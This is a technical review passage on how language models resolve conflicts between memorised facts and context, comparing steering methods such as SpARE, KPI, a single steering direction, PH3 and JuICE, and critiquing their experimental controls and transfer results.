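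SpARE had the highest score in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and direction. ActAdd is the most informative comparison because it uses the same split of prompts but no SAE. On NQ-Swap, SpARE beat it by 10 points when steering towards memory and by 26 when steering towards context. This supports using features, but SpARE also edits several layers and adapts to each prompt, so the SAE may not account for all of the improvement.

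Better-chosen examples in the prompt came much closer to SpARE. On NQ-Swap, SpARE led them by about four points both towards memory and towards context. On Macnoise, its lead towards memory was only about one point, less than the variation between runs, but its lead towards context was large because the examples backfired on all three models. A user who can write suitable examples can get much of the benefit on NQ-Swap without an SAE, but the Macnoise result shows that examples are unreliable.

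Even when SpARE steered it towards memory, Llama3-8B gave the memory answer to fewer than half of the NQ-Swap questions and fewer than a third of the Macnoise ones. This could be partly because the model didn't know some of the facts. Zhao and colleagues report checking that the model could answer the example questions without a document, but they don't report doing so for the test questions. The model's score on the test questions without a document would show how much higher the steered score could have gone.

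Exact match scores also leave out answers that match neither memory nor context. Without steering, memory and context answers together made up 69.3% of Llama3-8B's output on NQ-Swap, so nearly a third matched neither. Some of these may be correct answers in different words. The main results don't show how steering changed that share.

### Removing features isn't enough

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they dropped the caps and applied the same edit to every prompt, the results were close to those without steering. Adding only the wanted features made the model do worse than it did without steering, and removing only the unwanted features reduced exact match to zero in both directions.

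Zhao and colleagues read the zero as evidence that SpARE effectively removes the features behind the original behaviour. But if the context features only favoured "Rome", removing them should leave "Paris" as the answer, and the model gave neither. The model may also need the removed features to produce either answer, for example to identify what is being asked. Or subtracting twice a feature's activation may push the residual stream so far from its normal range that later layers can't use it. A test with $\alpha = 1$ would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers don't report whether they retuned $\alpha$ for the reduced versions.

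The full edit looks less disruptive. When Llama3-8B follows the context without steering, a few large values dominate its residual stream from about layer 19 onwards, and this pattern is weaker when it follows memory. SpARE's edits at layer 15 produced the same difference in the later layers. The conflict detector's accuracy also changed immediately, falling after an edit towards memory and rising after one towards context. So the steered model resembles one that made the same choice without steering, at least on these two measures. The researchers leave the reason for the change in the later layers to future work.

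Unlike the IRCAN experiments, the SpARE experiments don't include a run with randomly selected components. Such a run would show how much of the effect depends on the mutual-information ranking.

That control matters because mutual information measures only correlation. If a model usually relies on memory for questions about famous people, a feature that merely marks a person's name will be more active before answers from memory. SpARE may then select that feature even though strengthening it does not affect whether the model uses memory or context. The ranking also ignores the size of a feature's effect on later layers.

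In the appendices, Zhao and colleagues report tuning the method for each model on 128 questions set aside from each dataset. They report no experiment that tested whether features selected on NQ-Swap can steer a model on Macnoise, or the reverse. Their results therefore show that the procedure works on both datasets, but not that the same features work on both.

All the test questions have short answers, and SpARE edits only the last token before the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how well it would work on long answers or on questions that need several steps of reasoning. SpARE also needs an SAE for every layer it edits. They had to train their own for Llama2-7B, which took about 300 A100 GPU hours per layer, or roughly 1,200 hours for the four layers they edited. Some models have public SAEs, which make this training unnecessary.

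### One direction for the choice of source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction that encodes the choice, without using an SAE. They built pairs of prompts that contain the same false passage and the same question, but one prompt tells the model to ignore the context and the other tells it to consider only the context. They measured pair accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model answers both prompts correctly.

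Most of the passages came from BaseFakepedia, a collection of model-written paragraphs that argue for false claims across 23 kinds of fact. Its passages are therefore coherent, unlike the altered documents in NQ-Swap. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples until it could reliably follow either instruction.

They then searched for the layers that carry the instruction's effect by running both prompts of a pair and copying the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from memory to context or from context to memory. The context answer became probable only after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers pass on which source to use and later layers fetch the answer.

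Minder and colleagues also checked the feed-forward layers by copying outputs between two questions with different memory answers. Copying all the feed-forward outputs at the last token gave the new answer an average probability of at most 54%, compared with 86% when they copied attention outputs in seven layers. This agrees with PH3's finding that attention matters more at that position.

Next they looked for one direction $u$, a vector of length 1, in the residual stream after layer 16. They froze the model and replaced only the part of the vector that lies along $u$:

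$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - uu^{T})\,h_t + uu^{T}h_s$$

Here $h_t$ comes from the prompt whose answer they wanted to change, and $h_s$ comes from its partner with the opposite instruction. They adjusted $u$ until this replacement made the model give the partner's answer. SpARE ranks features by how strongly they are associated with an answer, whereas this procedure tests candidate directions by their effect on the answer.

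With $u$ found, the instruction is no longer necessary. The researchers removed it from the prompt and set the position along $u$ to a fixed value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - u^{T}h)\,u$$

They used $c = 6$ for context and $c = -6$ for memory. If, for example, the France prompt had a value of 1 along $u$, steering to memory would subtract 7 units of $u$ to reach $-6$. If its value were $-4$, the edit would subtract only 2. The size of the change therefore depends on the prompt even though $c$ is fixed, so this method's success is consistent with the failure of SpARE's version without caps.

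On the fine-tuned model, steering reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction. Minder and colleagues then used the same $u$ in related models:

- In the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never trained on the task, steering reached 73%, well above its score with a written instruction.
- In the base model with ten worked examples in the prompt, steering did better than the instruction and better than steering in the fine-tuned model.
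- In the base model without examples, pair accuracy was 0%, which the researchers attribute to its lack of training in following instructions.
- In a fine-tuned version of the base model, steering was relatively ineffective.

The results for the ordinary Instruct model and the prompted base model are good evidence that fine-tuning didn't create the direction $u$ from nothing. The researchers suggest that $u$ failed in the fine-tuned base model because that model's weights had probably moved furthest from those of the model where they found $u$.

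Versions of Llama-3.1 that separated the two instructions more along $u$ also had higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. Repeating the search in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B gave a direction that worked in each family.

It is less certain that $u$ governs the choice when the prompt contains no instruction. The training pairs differed only in whether the prompt said to ignore the context or to rely on it, so $u$ may represent a response to that instruction. Steering works without the instruction, which shows that later layers can use the direction, but it doesn't show that they normally use it when the model chooses between "Paris" and "Rome" without an instruction. Minder and colleagues leave open whether $u$ also affects instruction-following more generally.

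They also note that steering works better when the model can copy the answer. In their arithmetic task, the context may give a false result for a whole expression, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7, or change only one part of it, such as 5 + 1 = 8. The models were generally better at following the context when it gave the result of the whole expression.

Pair accuracy is a strict measure because it can't exceed the lower of the two separate success rates. If SpARE's test on NQ-Swap had scored pairs, Llama3-8B could have reached at most 47.51%. This doesn't show that Minder and colleagues' method is better, since the two groups used different models and prompts. Running both methods on the same model and questions would show which is better.

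### Filtering features by their effects on one another

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, kept the SAE but questioned SpARE's use of correlation to select features. In Gemma-2-9B, they strengthened the context features selected by mutual information one at a time. Most had little effect, but in layers 30 and 31, strengthening some single features changed more answers than SpARE's edit of the whole group. The most effective feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low by mutual information.

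Key Path Identification (KPI) filters a ranked list of context features by testing how they affect one another. Its candidates are the ten highest-ranked features in each layer within a range, such as layers 18 to 36 of Gemma-2-9B. KPI strengthens each candidate in turn and records, for that layer and each later one, the five features whose activations rise most. If any of these is also a candidate, KPI draws an arrow to it from the strengthened one. It then ranks the candidates by the number of arrows they receive.

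For instance, if strengthening any one of features A, B and C raises feature D, then D receives three arrows. Zhang and colleagues reason that several influences meet at D, while a feature that receives few arrows is either redundant or works by activating others. KPI then measures how the top-ranked features affect the model's answers, one feature at a time. The layer with the most effective feature becomes the key layer, and KPI strengthens the selected features in that layer and earlier layers without removing any.

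For Gemma-2-9B, KPI selected only 8 features using Macnoise and 11 using NQ-Swap, fewer than SpARE edits in a single layer. Building the graph took ten example prompts and about four hours on one GPU.

KPI steers only towards context. Zhang and colleagues tested it on questions where the unsteered model had answered from memory, and used another language model to judge whether the steered answer followed the altered document. They also applied the settings found on each dataset to FaithEval, a benchmark with passages written from scratch to support false answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the context.

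| Features from | Model | Same dataset: SpARE | Same dataset: KPI | FaithEval: none | FaithEval: SpARE | FaithEval: KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 51.7 | 22.4 | 58.1 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 60.9 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| Macnoise | Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 20.0 | 61.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 11.1 | 60.2 |
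| | Gemma-2-9B | 43.0 | 75.8 | 52.0 | 60.4 | 61.4 |

KPI did better than SpARE in all six comparisons on the original datasets. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 18% relative to SpARE's score, which corresponds to about 10 percentage points. More than half of that improvement comes from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise. KPI's mean lead in the other five comparisons was 5.6 points.

The choice of layers probably explains part of the large gain on Gemma-2-9B. SpARE edits layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 but skips layers 26 to 28. Five of the eight features that KPI selected on Macnoise are in those skipped layers, including both features in KPI's key layer, 28. Zhang and colleagues also attribute SpARE's low score to its choice of layers. Running SpARE on layers 24 to 28 would show how much KPI gains from its filter.

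The experiments also don't show how much the arrows in the graph contribute. KPI tests features directly on the answers as well, so a simpler method could skip the graph and keep the features that did best in that test. Zhang and colleagues show that the full set for Gemma-2-9B works better than any of its features alone, but they don't compare it with a set chosen by individual effects.

The SpARE experiments lacked a cross-dataset test, which FaithEval provides. SpARE's settings were meant to increase context answers, but they reduced them by 29 to 37 points in both Llama models. In Gemma-2-9B, settings from NQ-Swap made little difference and those from Macnoise helped. KPI raised the score every time. A competing group ran SpARE with strengths chosen for other prompts, so a weaker edit might have done less damage. Even so, features that help on altered documents can harm a model when the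 passages change.

KPI also did less harm on questions whose documents agreed with the model's memory. On these questions, models kept 95% to 99% accuracy with KPI and 77% to 95% with SpARE.

Of the features KPI selected on Macnoise, 6 of 8 were also selected on NQ-Swap for Gemma-2-9B, 6 of 10 for Llama-3-8B and 3 of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has 131,072 features, so chance would produce far less overlap. Some features are therefore useful for both sets of altered documents, but in Llama-3.1-8B most of the selected features depend on which set the researchers used.

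KPI and the single direction of Minder and colleagues may act on different steps. Both groups studied the Llama-3.1-8B family, but Minder and colleagues edit layer 16, where the model appears to encode which source to use, while KPI's key layer is 23, just before the layer that seems to fetch the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, strengthening KPI's main feature made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the document. KPI could therefore help the model copy "Rome" after the choice of source, rather than change that choice. Researchers could test this by applying KPI's edit at layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B while holding the value along $u$ at its memory setting in layer 16. If the model still answered "Rome", KPI's features would not need the earlier signal to favour context.

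## Does a head keep its role when the conflict changes?

SpARE selects its context features to make a model follow the context more often, but on FaithEval's passages they made two Llama models follow it less often. The questions were new as well as the passages. Li and colleagues looked for a similar reversal in attention heads, but kept the facts the same and changed only how the prompt presents the false answer.

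Their main test uses a 26-layer Gemma model and the capitals it names correctly when the prompt contains no false statement. Each country appears in three prompts. The clean prompt is "The name of the capital city of France is". The substitution conflict gives the same sentence with "Beijing" at the end, then repeats it without an ending for the model to complete. The coherent conflict gives the Beijing passage, followed by a question and the start of the answer.

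### Silencing whole blocks

Li and colleagues first knocked out one layer's attention block, its feed-forward block or both, and measured how the probability of the memory answer changed. Almost every knockout lowered that probability on clean prompts, and almost every knockout raised it after the coherent passage. After the single false sentence, some knockouts raised it and others lowered it.

Knocking out an attention block made the memory answer more likely on all three kinds of prompt for six of the 26 blocks. Knocking out a feed-forward block did so for only one block, and knocking out a complete layer never did.

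The test is strict, so these counts are weaker evidence against fixed roles than they seem. On a clean prompt, "Paris" is usually already much more probable than the alternatives, so its probability has little room to rise. After the coherent passage, its probability averages about 0.03, so it has little room to fall. A knockout that only makes the model less certain will therefore lower the probability of the memory answer on the clean prompt and raise it after the passage.

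For example, suppose a knockout halves the gap between the logits of "Paris" and "Beijing", and every other answer has negligible probability. If "Paris" leads by 5 on the clean prompt, its probability drops from 0.993 to 0.924. If "Paris" trails by 3.5 after the passage, its probability rises from 0.029 to 0.148. The knockout halved the gap both times, so the silenced block need not have favoured either source.

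A head that only copies the false answer also has nothing to copy in the clean prompt. Silencing it should therefore leave "Paris" almost unchanged, and a tiny change up or down would decide whether it counts as consistent. Each block contains several heads, so the counts don't isolate the effect of any one head.

### Two heads that reverse

Experiments on single heads give the better evidence. Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time on the substitution prompts and picked the four whose removal raised the context answer most. They then removed the same four heads on the coherent prompts. The table gives the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points. Head 8.0 means layer 8, head 0.

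| Head removed | Context answer, substitution | Context answer, coherent | Memory answer, substitution | Memory answer, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| 15.6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| 9.3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| 13.5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

After the single false sentence, removing any of the four makes "Beijing" more likely and "Paris" less likely. With the head in place the model therefore leans towards "Paris", so all four act as memory heads. Heads 8.0 and 15.6 still do so after the coherent passage. But removing 9.3 or 13.5 now makes "Beijing" less likely and "Paris" more likely, which means these two act as context heads there. (Li and colleagues use the names the other way round. They call all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context answer, so in their wording two context heads turn into memory heads.)

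The reversals are large. For head 9.3, the context answer's probability moves by 13 points in one direction and 17 in the other. Pruning this head to make the model follow a one-sentence update would also make it less likely to follow a longer passage with the same update.

It is less clear that the two heads switched to the opposite role. Silencing almost any block raised the probability of the memory answer after the coherent passage, so a similar rise for 9.3 could be the general effect of disturbing a very confident prediction. If so, the head stopped helping memory but didn't start helping context. Removing typical heads from the same layers would show how large the general effect is, and reporting logits instead of probabilities would reduce floor and ceiling effects. The general effect can't explain the results for heads 8.0 and 15.6, whose removal still raised the probability of the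 context answer.

The table also suggests that these heads do different things on the short prompt. Removing head 8.0 adds 18 points to "Beijing" but takes only 3 from "Paris", so the other 15 must come from words that match neither answer. Head 8.0 therefore seems more likely to suppress the copied word, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small, than to retrieve "Paris". Head 9.3 is a better candidate for retrieval, since 8 of the 13 points that "Beijing" gains when it is removed come from "Paris".

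This result covers only four heads, one model and one kind of fact. The coherent prompt also differs from the short one in length, repetition and wording, three properties that Fouilhé and colleagues varied separately. Knocking out heads 9.3 and 13.5 on Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts would show which property causes the reversal. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) ranked heads on both kinds of conflict in six models, but they compared base models with instruction-tuned ones and did not compare the two kinds of conflict.

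### How the same weights can favour both answers

A head's weights are the same for every prompt, but the vectors it reads from the residual stream are not.

A head can switch from favouring memory to favouring context without any change to its weights. In an invented example, a head attends to both "France" and the false capital, "Beijing". Attending to "France" raises the model's score for "Paris", and attending to "Beijing" raises its score for "Beijing". Before the softmax, the attention scores are 2 for "France" and 1 for "Beijing". If each word appears once, the head puts 73% of its attention on "France" and 27% on "Beijing", so on balance it favours memory. If the passage mentions Beijing three times and each copy scores 1, the three copies together get 52% of the attention and "France" gets 48%, so the head slightly favours context.

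Earlier layers can change the outcome in the same way. If an earlier head has marked "Beijing" as the stated capital, a later head that responds to this mark will score "Beijing" higher. Removing the earlier head removes the mark, so the later head may favour "France" again. Li and colleagues conclude that a component's influence depends on the residual stream it receives from earlier layers.

Li and colleagues call this the "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", a term adapted from research on neurons that represent several unrelated things. It covers two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a head's role changes with its input. The second is that influential heads they studied "simultaneously contribute to both memory and context", as the published abstract puts it.

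The table of four heads supports the first claim but can't establish the second, that a head contributes to both answers at once. In all eight comparisons, the two answers move in opposite directions. Because the answers compete for probability, this could happen whether a head raises both logits or only one. To show that a head raises both, researchers would have to measure the two logits separately on the same prompt and find that both fall when they remove the head.

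### When helpful interventions counteract each other

If a late head's role depends on earlier heads, we can't predict the effect of removing both by adding up their separate effects. Li and colleagues tested this on the coherent prompts. Using a small part of the data, they found and ranked the heads whose individual removal made the memory answer more likely. They then removed the top-ranked heads together on the remaining prompts.

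| Heads removed | Probability of the memory answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing ten heads instead of three lowered the score by 10 points, although removing any one of the additional heads by itself had raised it. Li and colleagues suggest that removing the early heads changes how the later ones behave. They compare this with the "Hydra effect", in which one layer compensates for the removal of another. If removing the early heads turns a later context head into a memory head, removing that later head too loses useful information.

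General damage could produce the same numbers. A model with ten heads missing may spread its probability over many wrong words, which would lower the probability of "Paris" without any head changing its role. The probability of "Beijing" would help distinguish these explanations. If it recovered between three and ten removals, the later removals would have reversed some of the effect of the earlier ones. If it kept falling while other words gained, damage would be the more likely cause.

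Work on other tasks gives the first explanation some support. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer whose heads attend to the same things on average but differ on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the model worse. The paper attributes this to a form of superposition, but calls the evidence preliminary.

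The result matters for any method that scores heads separately and then edits them as a group, as PH3 does. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a study of how words in the prompt distract models, criticizes an earlier head-finding method for considering each head in isolation. PH3 partly avoids this problem because its users choose the number of heads by testing whole groups on a development set. In the table above, such a test would have led them to choose three heads, but it would not have shown them how to use the other seven.

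### JuICE: choose consistent heads and run the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to address both problems. It selects heads that have the same effect across kinds of conflict, and it runs the model a second time to deal with interactions between heads.

For the selection, JuICE needs only four examples. When the aim is to strengthen memory, each example comes as a clean prompt, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict. JuICE scales one head at a time by several factors and adds up the changes in the probability of the desired answer:

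$$S_j(h) = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\alpha}\Big[P\big(y \mid x_j,\ do(H_h = (1+\alpha)H_h)\big) - P(y \mid x_j)\Big]$$

Here $x_j$ is the version of the example with conflict type $j$, $y$ is the desired answer and $H_h$ is the head's output. An $\alpha$ of 1 doubles the output, and an $\alpha$ of −1 removes it. JuICE computes one score with positive values of $\alpha$ to find heads worth strengthening and another with negative values to find heads worth weakening.

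JuICE then discards every head whose score is negative for any conflict type. This filter should reject heads like 9.3 and 13.5, since removing them helps memory on one kind of prompt and hurts it on another. JuICE adds up each remaining head's scores across the conflict types and keeps the best heads on each list, five in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones.

To answer a new prompt, JuICE runs the model once without changes and saves the outputs of the selected heads. It runs the model again on the same prompt and adds a scaled copy of each saved output:

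$$H_h' = \tilde{H}_h + \beta\,H_h^{(1)}$$

In this formula, $H_h^{(1)}$ is head $h$'s saved output from the first run, and $\tilde{H}_h$ is its output in the second run, after JuICE has changed the earlier heads. The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads that JuICE strengthens and negative for those it weakens.

The saved copy matters most for late heads. After JuICE weakens the early heads, a late head may compute something quite different. A single-run method that scales the head's current output could therefore suppress useful new information. JuICE avoids this by subtracting the saved output from the new one.

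JuICE needs a validation set as well as the four examples, because Li and colleagues used one to choose the values of $\beta$. They tried values up to 5 to strengthen heads and down to −3 to weaken them. At −3, JuICE reverses a head's output, which can exaggerate the head's normal influence. JuICE also needs two runs, like context-aware decoding (CAD), whereas PH3 needs one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that JuICE may not suit applications where efficiency comes first.

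### How well JuICE works

Li and colleagues selected heads using only facts about capitals, then tested the memory direction on ParaConflict, a collection of six kinds of fact. They compared JuICE with PH3 and with JuNE ("Just Run Once"), which uses JuICE's heads but scales their current outputs in a single run. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the six kinds. The PH3 figures are for the version that used 200 examples to find its heads.

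| Model | Clean, unsteered | Substitution: PH3 | Substitution: JuNE | Substitution: JuICE | Coherent: PH3 | Coherent: JuNE | Coherent: JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.1 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.5 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| Olmo-7B | 77.0 | 78.4 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.5 |
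| Phi2 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| StableLM2 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 71.8 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 63.5 |

Without steering, the models' averages ranged from 11.0% to 31.8% after a single false sentence and were no higher than 1.8% after a coherent passage. JuICE raised Gemma's average from 11.3% to 75.3% after the single sentence and from 0.2% to 73.4% after the passage. Both results are close to the 78.1% Gemma scored from memory alone, with no false statement in the prompt.

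In two of the six models, PH3 does about as well as JuICE on substitution conflicts, the kind PH3 was built for. It scores 78.4% to JuICE's 77.5% on Olmo and is half a point behind on LLaMA2. But on coherent passages JuICE leads in every model, by 4 points on Olmo and by 20 to 50 points on the others. When PH3 had only the same four examples as JuICE, its average on coherent passages in Gemma was 0.1%, no better than without steering.

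JuNE's results help separate the effect of head selection from that of the second run. JuNE beats PH3 on coherent passages in all six models, but does worse on substitution conflicts in three of them. We would expect this if PH3's heads are specialized for one-sentence conflicts, while JuICE's are less powerful there but more dependable elsewhere. However, JuNE can strengthen or reverse heads while PH3 can only set them to zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate head selection. Testing JuICE without the consistency filter would show more directly how much the filter contributes.

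The effect of the second run is easier to judge because it is the only difference between JuICE and JuNE. It added about 16 points on Gemma's substitution conflicts and 21 on its coherent ones, but only 3 on Olmo's coherent passages.

PH3 may also be somewhat weaker here than in its original form. Jin and colleagues tried pruning up to 15 per cent of the heads, but Li and colleagues describe the same settings as numbers of heads. If that description is literal, Li and colleagues pruned at most 15 of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads, or about 1.5 per cent.

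The clean prompts provide a check for side effects, a check that Jin and colleagues left out. PH3 lowered Gemma's average on these prompts from 78.1% to 61.2%, so removing the chosen heads also damaged ordinary recall. In the other five models, PH3 changed the average by two points or less. JuICE never lowered a model's average by more than 0.3 points, and it raised StableLM2's from 59.8% to 69.6%. Such gains suggest that some models had stored more facts than they recalled from the clean prompts alone.

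When Li and colleagues steered towards context on five other datasets, JuICE had the highest average in all six models. In Gemma it reached 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for PH3, 52.4% for JuNE and 45.0% without steering. In Phi2 it beat CAD by only 0.3 points. JuNE did worse than PH3 in four of the six models, so JuICE's advantage over PH3 in those four depends on the second run. Li and colleagues describe three versions of each prompt only for the factual datasets, and a consistency filter is of little use when there is only one kind of conflict.

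JuICE was also tested on randomly reworded prompts, for example ones opening with "As we all know" or "According to the textbook", with the intervention unchanged. Gemma averaged 64.5% on substitution conflicts, about 11 points lower than with the original wording, and LLaMA3 averaged 70.8%, about 13 points lower. Without steering, both models scored around 2%. The selected heads therefore remain useful under new wording, but part of their effect depends on the prompt format.

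### A two-layer model with one shared head

Li and colleagues also built a small theoretical model to show how one head can support both memory and context. The model has two layers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer.

The model learns two tasks. In factual recall, a subject such as "France" appears somewhere among irrelevant words, the sequence ends with a query word $q$, and the model must give the answer it has learned for the subject. In induction, $q$ appears earlier with some word $b$ right after it, and when $q$ appears again at the end, the model must repeat $b$. The tasks conflict when a sequence contains both a subject and an earlier $q$ followed by $b$, because the model can then give either the answer it learned for the subject (the memory answer) or $b$ (the context answer).

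The first head copies information from each word to the next, so the position of $b$ carries a mark that $q$ came before it. The second head produces the answer. Four constants describe its weights:

- $C_1$ is its attention score for a position with that mark.
- $C_2$ is its attention score for a subject.
- $C_3$ is how strongly it repeats the word it finds at the marked position.
- $C_4$ is how strongly it turns a subject into the learned answer.

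In a sequence of $T$ words, every other position has a score of about 0 and so contributes $\exp(0) = 1$ to the softmax. The logits of the two answers are then

$$L_c = \frac{C_3\exp(C_1)}{\exp(C_1)+\exp(C_2)+T-2}, \qquad L_m = \frac{C_4\exp(C_2)}{\exp(C_1)+\exp(C_2)+T-2}$$

The denominators are identical, so the model gives the memory answer if $\exp(C_1)\,C_3 < \exp(C_2)\,C_4$ and the context answer otherwise.

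With $T = 10$, $C_1 = 4$, $C_2 = 2$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, the context side is $54.6 \times 1 = 54.6$ and the memory side is $7.39 \times 2 = 14.8$. The context answer therefore has the higher logit, 0.780 compared with 0.211 for the memory answer. If the model had stored the fact more firmly, with $C_4 = 8$, the memory side would be 59.1 and the memory answer would have the higher logit. Li and colleagues link this to Yu and colleagues' finding that models rely on memory more often for facts that are common in their training data.

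If we return to $C_4 = 2$ and remove the first head, the mark on $b$ disappears, so the second head gives $b$ no more attention than any irrelevant word. The denominator becomes $\exp(2) + 9 = 16.39$. The memory answer's logit rises to $14.78/16.39 = 0.902$, and the context answer's logit falls to $1/16.39 = 0.061$. The second head now strongly favours memory instead of context, although its weights are the same.

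Testing the heads separately would be misleading. Removing only the second head also eliminates the context answer's lead, because both logits drop to about zero, so a score based on the difference between the two answers would label both heads as context heads. But removing both leaves the model with no information about either answer, so it can only guess.

JuICE handles this case correctly. With $\beta = -1$, the second run removes the first head's output, which lets the second head compute its new values of 0.902 for memory and 0.061 for context. JuICE then subtracts the values it saved in the first run:

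$$0.902 - 0.211 = 0.691 \quad\text{(memory)}, \qquad 0.061 - 0.780 = -0.719 \quad\text{(context)}$$

The memory answer is now well ahead. Removing only the first head would also put it well ahead, and that needs just one run. Running twice beats removing both heads in this example, but that doesn't prove it beats a better choice of which heads to remove. We could find that choice here with a development set like PH3's.

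### What the theory proves

The construction proves that a transformer can solve both tasks perfectly with a single head that serves both memory and context. A head therefore does not have to serve only one of them, and a conflict can arise in a model that makes no mistakes on either task it was trained for.

Li and colleagues also show that gradient descent can produce such a head, but under much stronger assumptions. They assume that the first layer is already learned, ignore word positions, and replace softmax attention with linear attention. They also assume that the vectors for different words are exactly perpendicular and that each item appears only once in the training data. Under these conditions, two large training steps are enough to produce the head in expectation.

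This doesn't prove that the heads in Gemma work the same way. The small model has only one head in its second layer, so it cannot use one head there for memory and another for context. Gemma has several heads per layer and could at least partly separate the two roles. Adding a second head to the small model's upper layer and training it from a random start would test whether gradient descent still produces heads that handle both.

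The theory also doesn't cover the reversals in Gemma, where heads 9.3 and 13.5 changed their effects because the prompt changed. The proof covers only the small model's second head, which changes roles when an earlier head is removed. Both changes happen because a head responds to its input.

### The heads that don't reverse

One argument for fixed roles is that JuICE itself uses a fixed list of heads. It uses four examples about capitals to pick five or ten heads for each direction of scaling, then applies the same list to clean prompts, short conflicts and long passages about other kinds of facts. This shouldn't work if roles changed freely with every prompt.

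The table of four heads supports the objection, since heads 8.0 and 15.6 kept the same effect under both kinds of conflict. The evidence refutes Jin and colleagues' suggestion that memory heads and context heads are mutually exclusive, if they meant it to cover all influential heads. It also supports Fouilhé and colleagues' warning that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that some heads favour the same source across several kinds of prompt.

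JuICE's success does not prove that weaker claim either. Li and colleagues report results for whole groups of heads, and a group can steer a model even if some of its heads have the opposite effect on some prompts. JuICE also fixes only the list of heads and the scaling factors in advance. What it adds in the second run comes from the outputs saved in the first, so it varies with the prompt.

We also don't know how common stable heads are. The counts of six attention blocks and one feed-forward block don't answer this, and neither does JuICE's selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring heads that pass its filter. The filter may also wrongly reject heads that only copy the false answer. Their score on clean prompts should be close to zero, so with just four examples it could come out positive or negative. Scoring every head on hundreds of prompts of each kind, with error margins, would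 give a better estimate. We could then count how many heads clearly keep their sign, how many clearly reverse and how many have no measurable effect on one of the two conflicts.

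## Do components found on one task work on another?

A head that favours memory in every kind of prompt about capitals may still have no influence on questions about books. The experiments with heads 9.3 and 13.5 changed how the prompt presents the false answer but kept the facts the same, whereas tests of transfer change the facts, the documents or the whole task. Jin and colleagues called their heads "universal" after such a test, but papers use the word "generalization" for results of very different strength.

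### Repeating a search, reusing a ranking, reusing a set

PH3's "cross-model generalization" means only that the procedure works on more than one model. Jin and colleagues scored the heads of eight models from scratch and pruned different heads in each. No component could have carried over from one model to another, because the heads of different models don't correspond.

Reusing a ranking is a harder test. Researchers rank the heads once, on capitals for example, and then use examples from the new task to decide how many of the top heads to prune. The hardest test reuses the exact set of heads, with no examples from the new task. Anyone who wants to search once and then deploy the model on questions nobody anticipated needs heads that pass this last test.

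Suppose a search using questions about capitals ranks heads A, B, C and D in that order, and pruning only A and B works best for those questions. If pruning all four works best for questions about languages, the ranking has transferred but the set of heads to prune has not. If pruning nothing works best for questions about books, neither the ranking nor the set has transferred.

Jin and colleagues reused their World Capital ranking on other relations, but they don't say which dataset supplied the examples for choosing the pruning rate. If the examples were all about capitals, they tested whether the exact set of pruned components transfers, but if each dataset had its own examples, the pruning rate could differ between datasets and they tested only whether the ranking transfers.

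### PH3 on other facts about geography

The new relations were the official language of a country or city, the country a city belongs to, and the continent a country is on. The table shows the percentage of memory answers before and after PH3 pruned heads to increase that percentage. The means for the three new relations are calculated from the results for individual models.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL: none | GPT-2 XL: PH3 | LLaMA2-7B: none | LLaMA2-7B: PH3 | Eight models: none | Eight models: PH3 |
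|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 59.2 | 97.9 | 46.3 | 98.1 | 49.7 | 93.7 |
| Official Language | 42.2 | 74.4 | 18.8 | 73.7 | 27.2 | 71.2 |
| Country | 37.2 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 76.9 | 37.5 | 54.7 |
| Continent | 41.5 | 53.1 | 30.9 | 90.5 | 28.4 | 54.9 |

Transfer to languages was strong, with an average gain of 44 points, the same as on capitals. On countries the average gain was only 17 points, and Pythia-6.9B rose only from 41.3% to 41.8%. LLaMA2-7B did well on every task. GPT-2 XL, the model on which Jin and colleagues developed most of their account, gained only 14 points on countries and 12 on continents.

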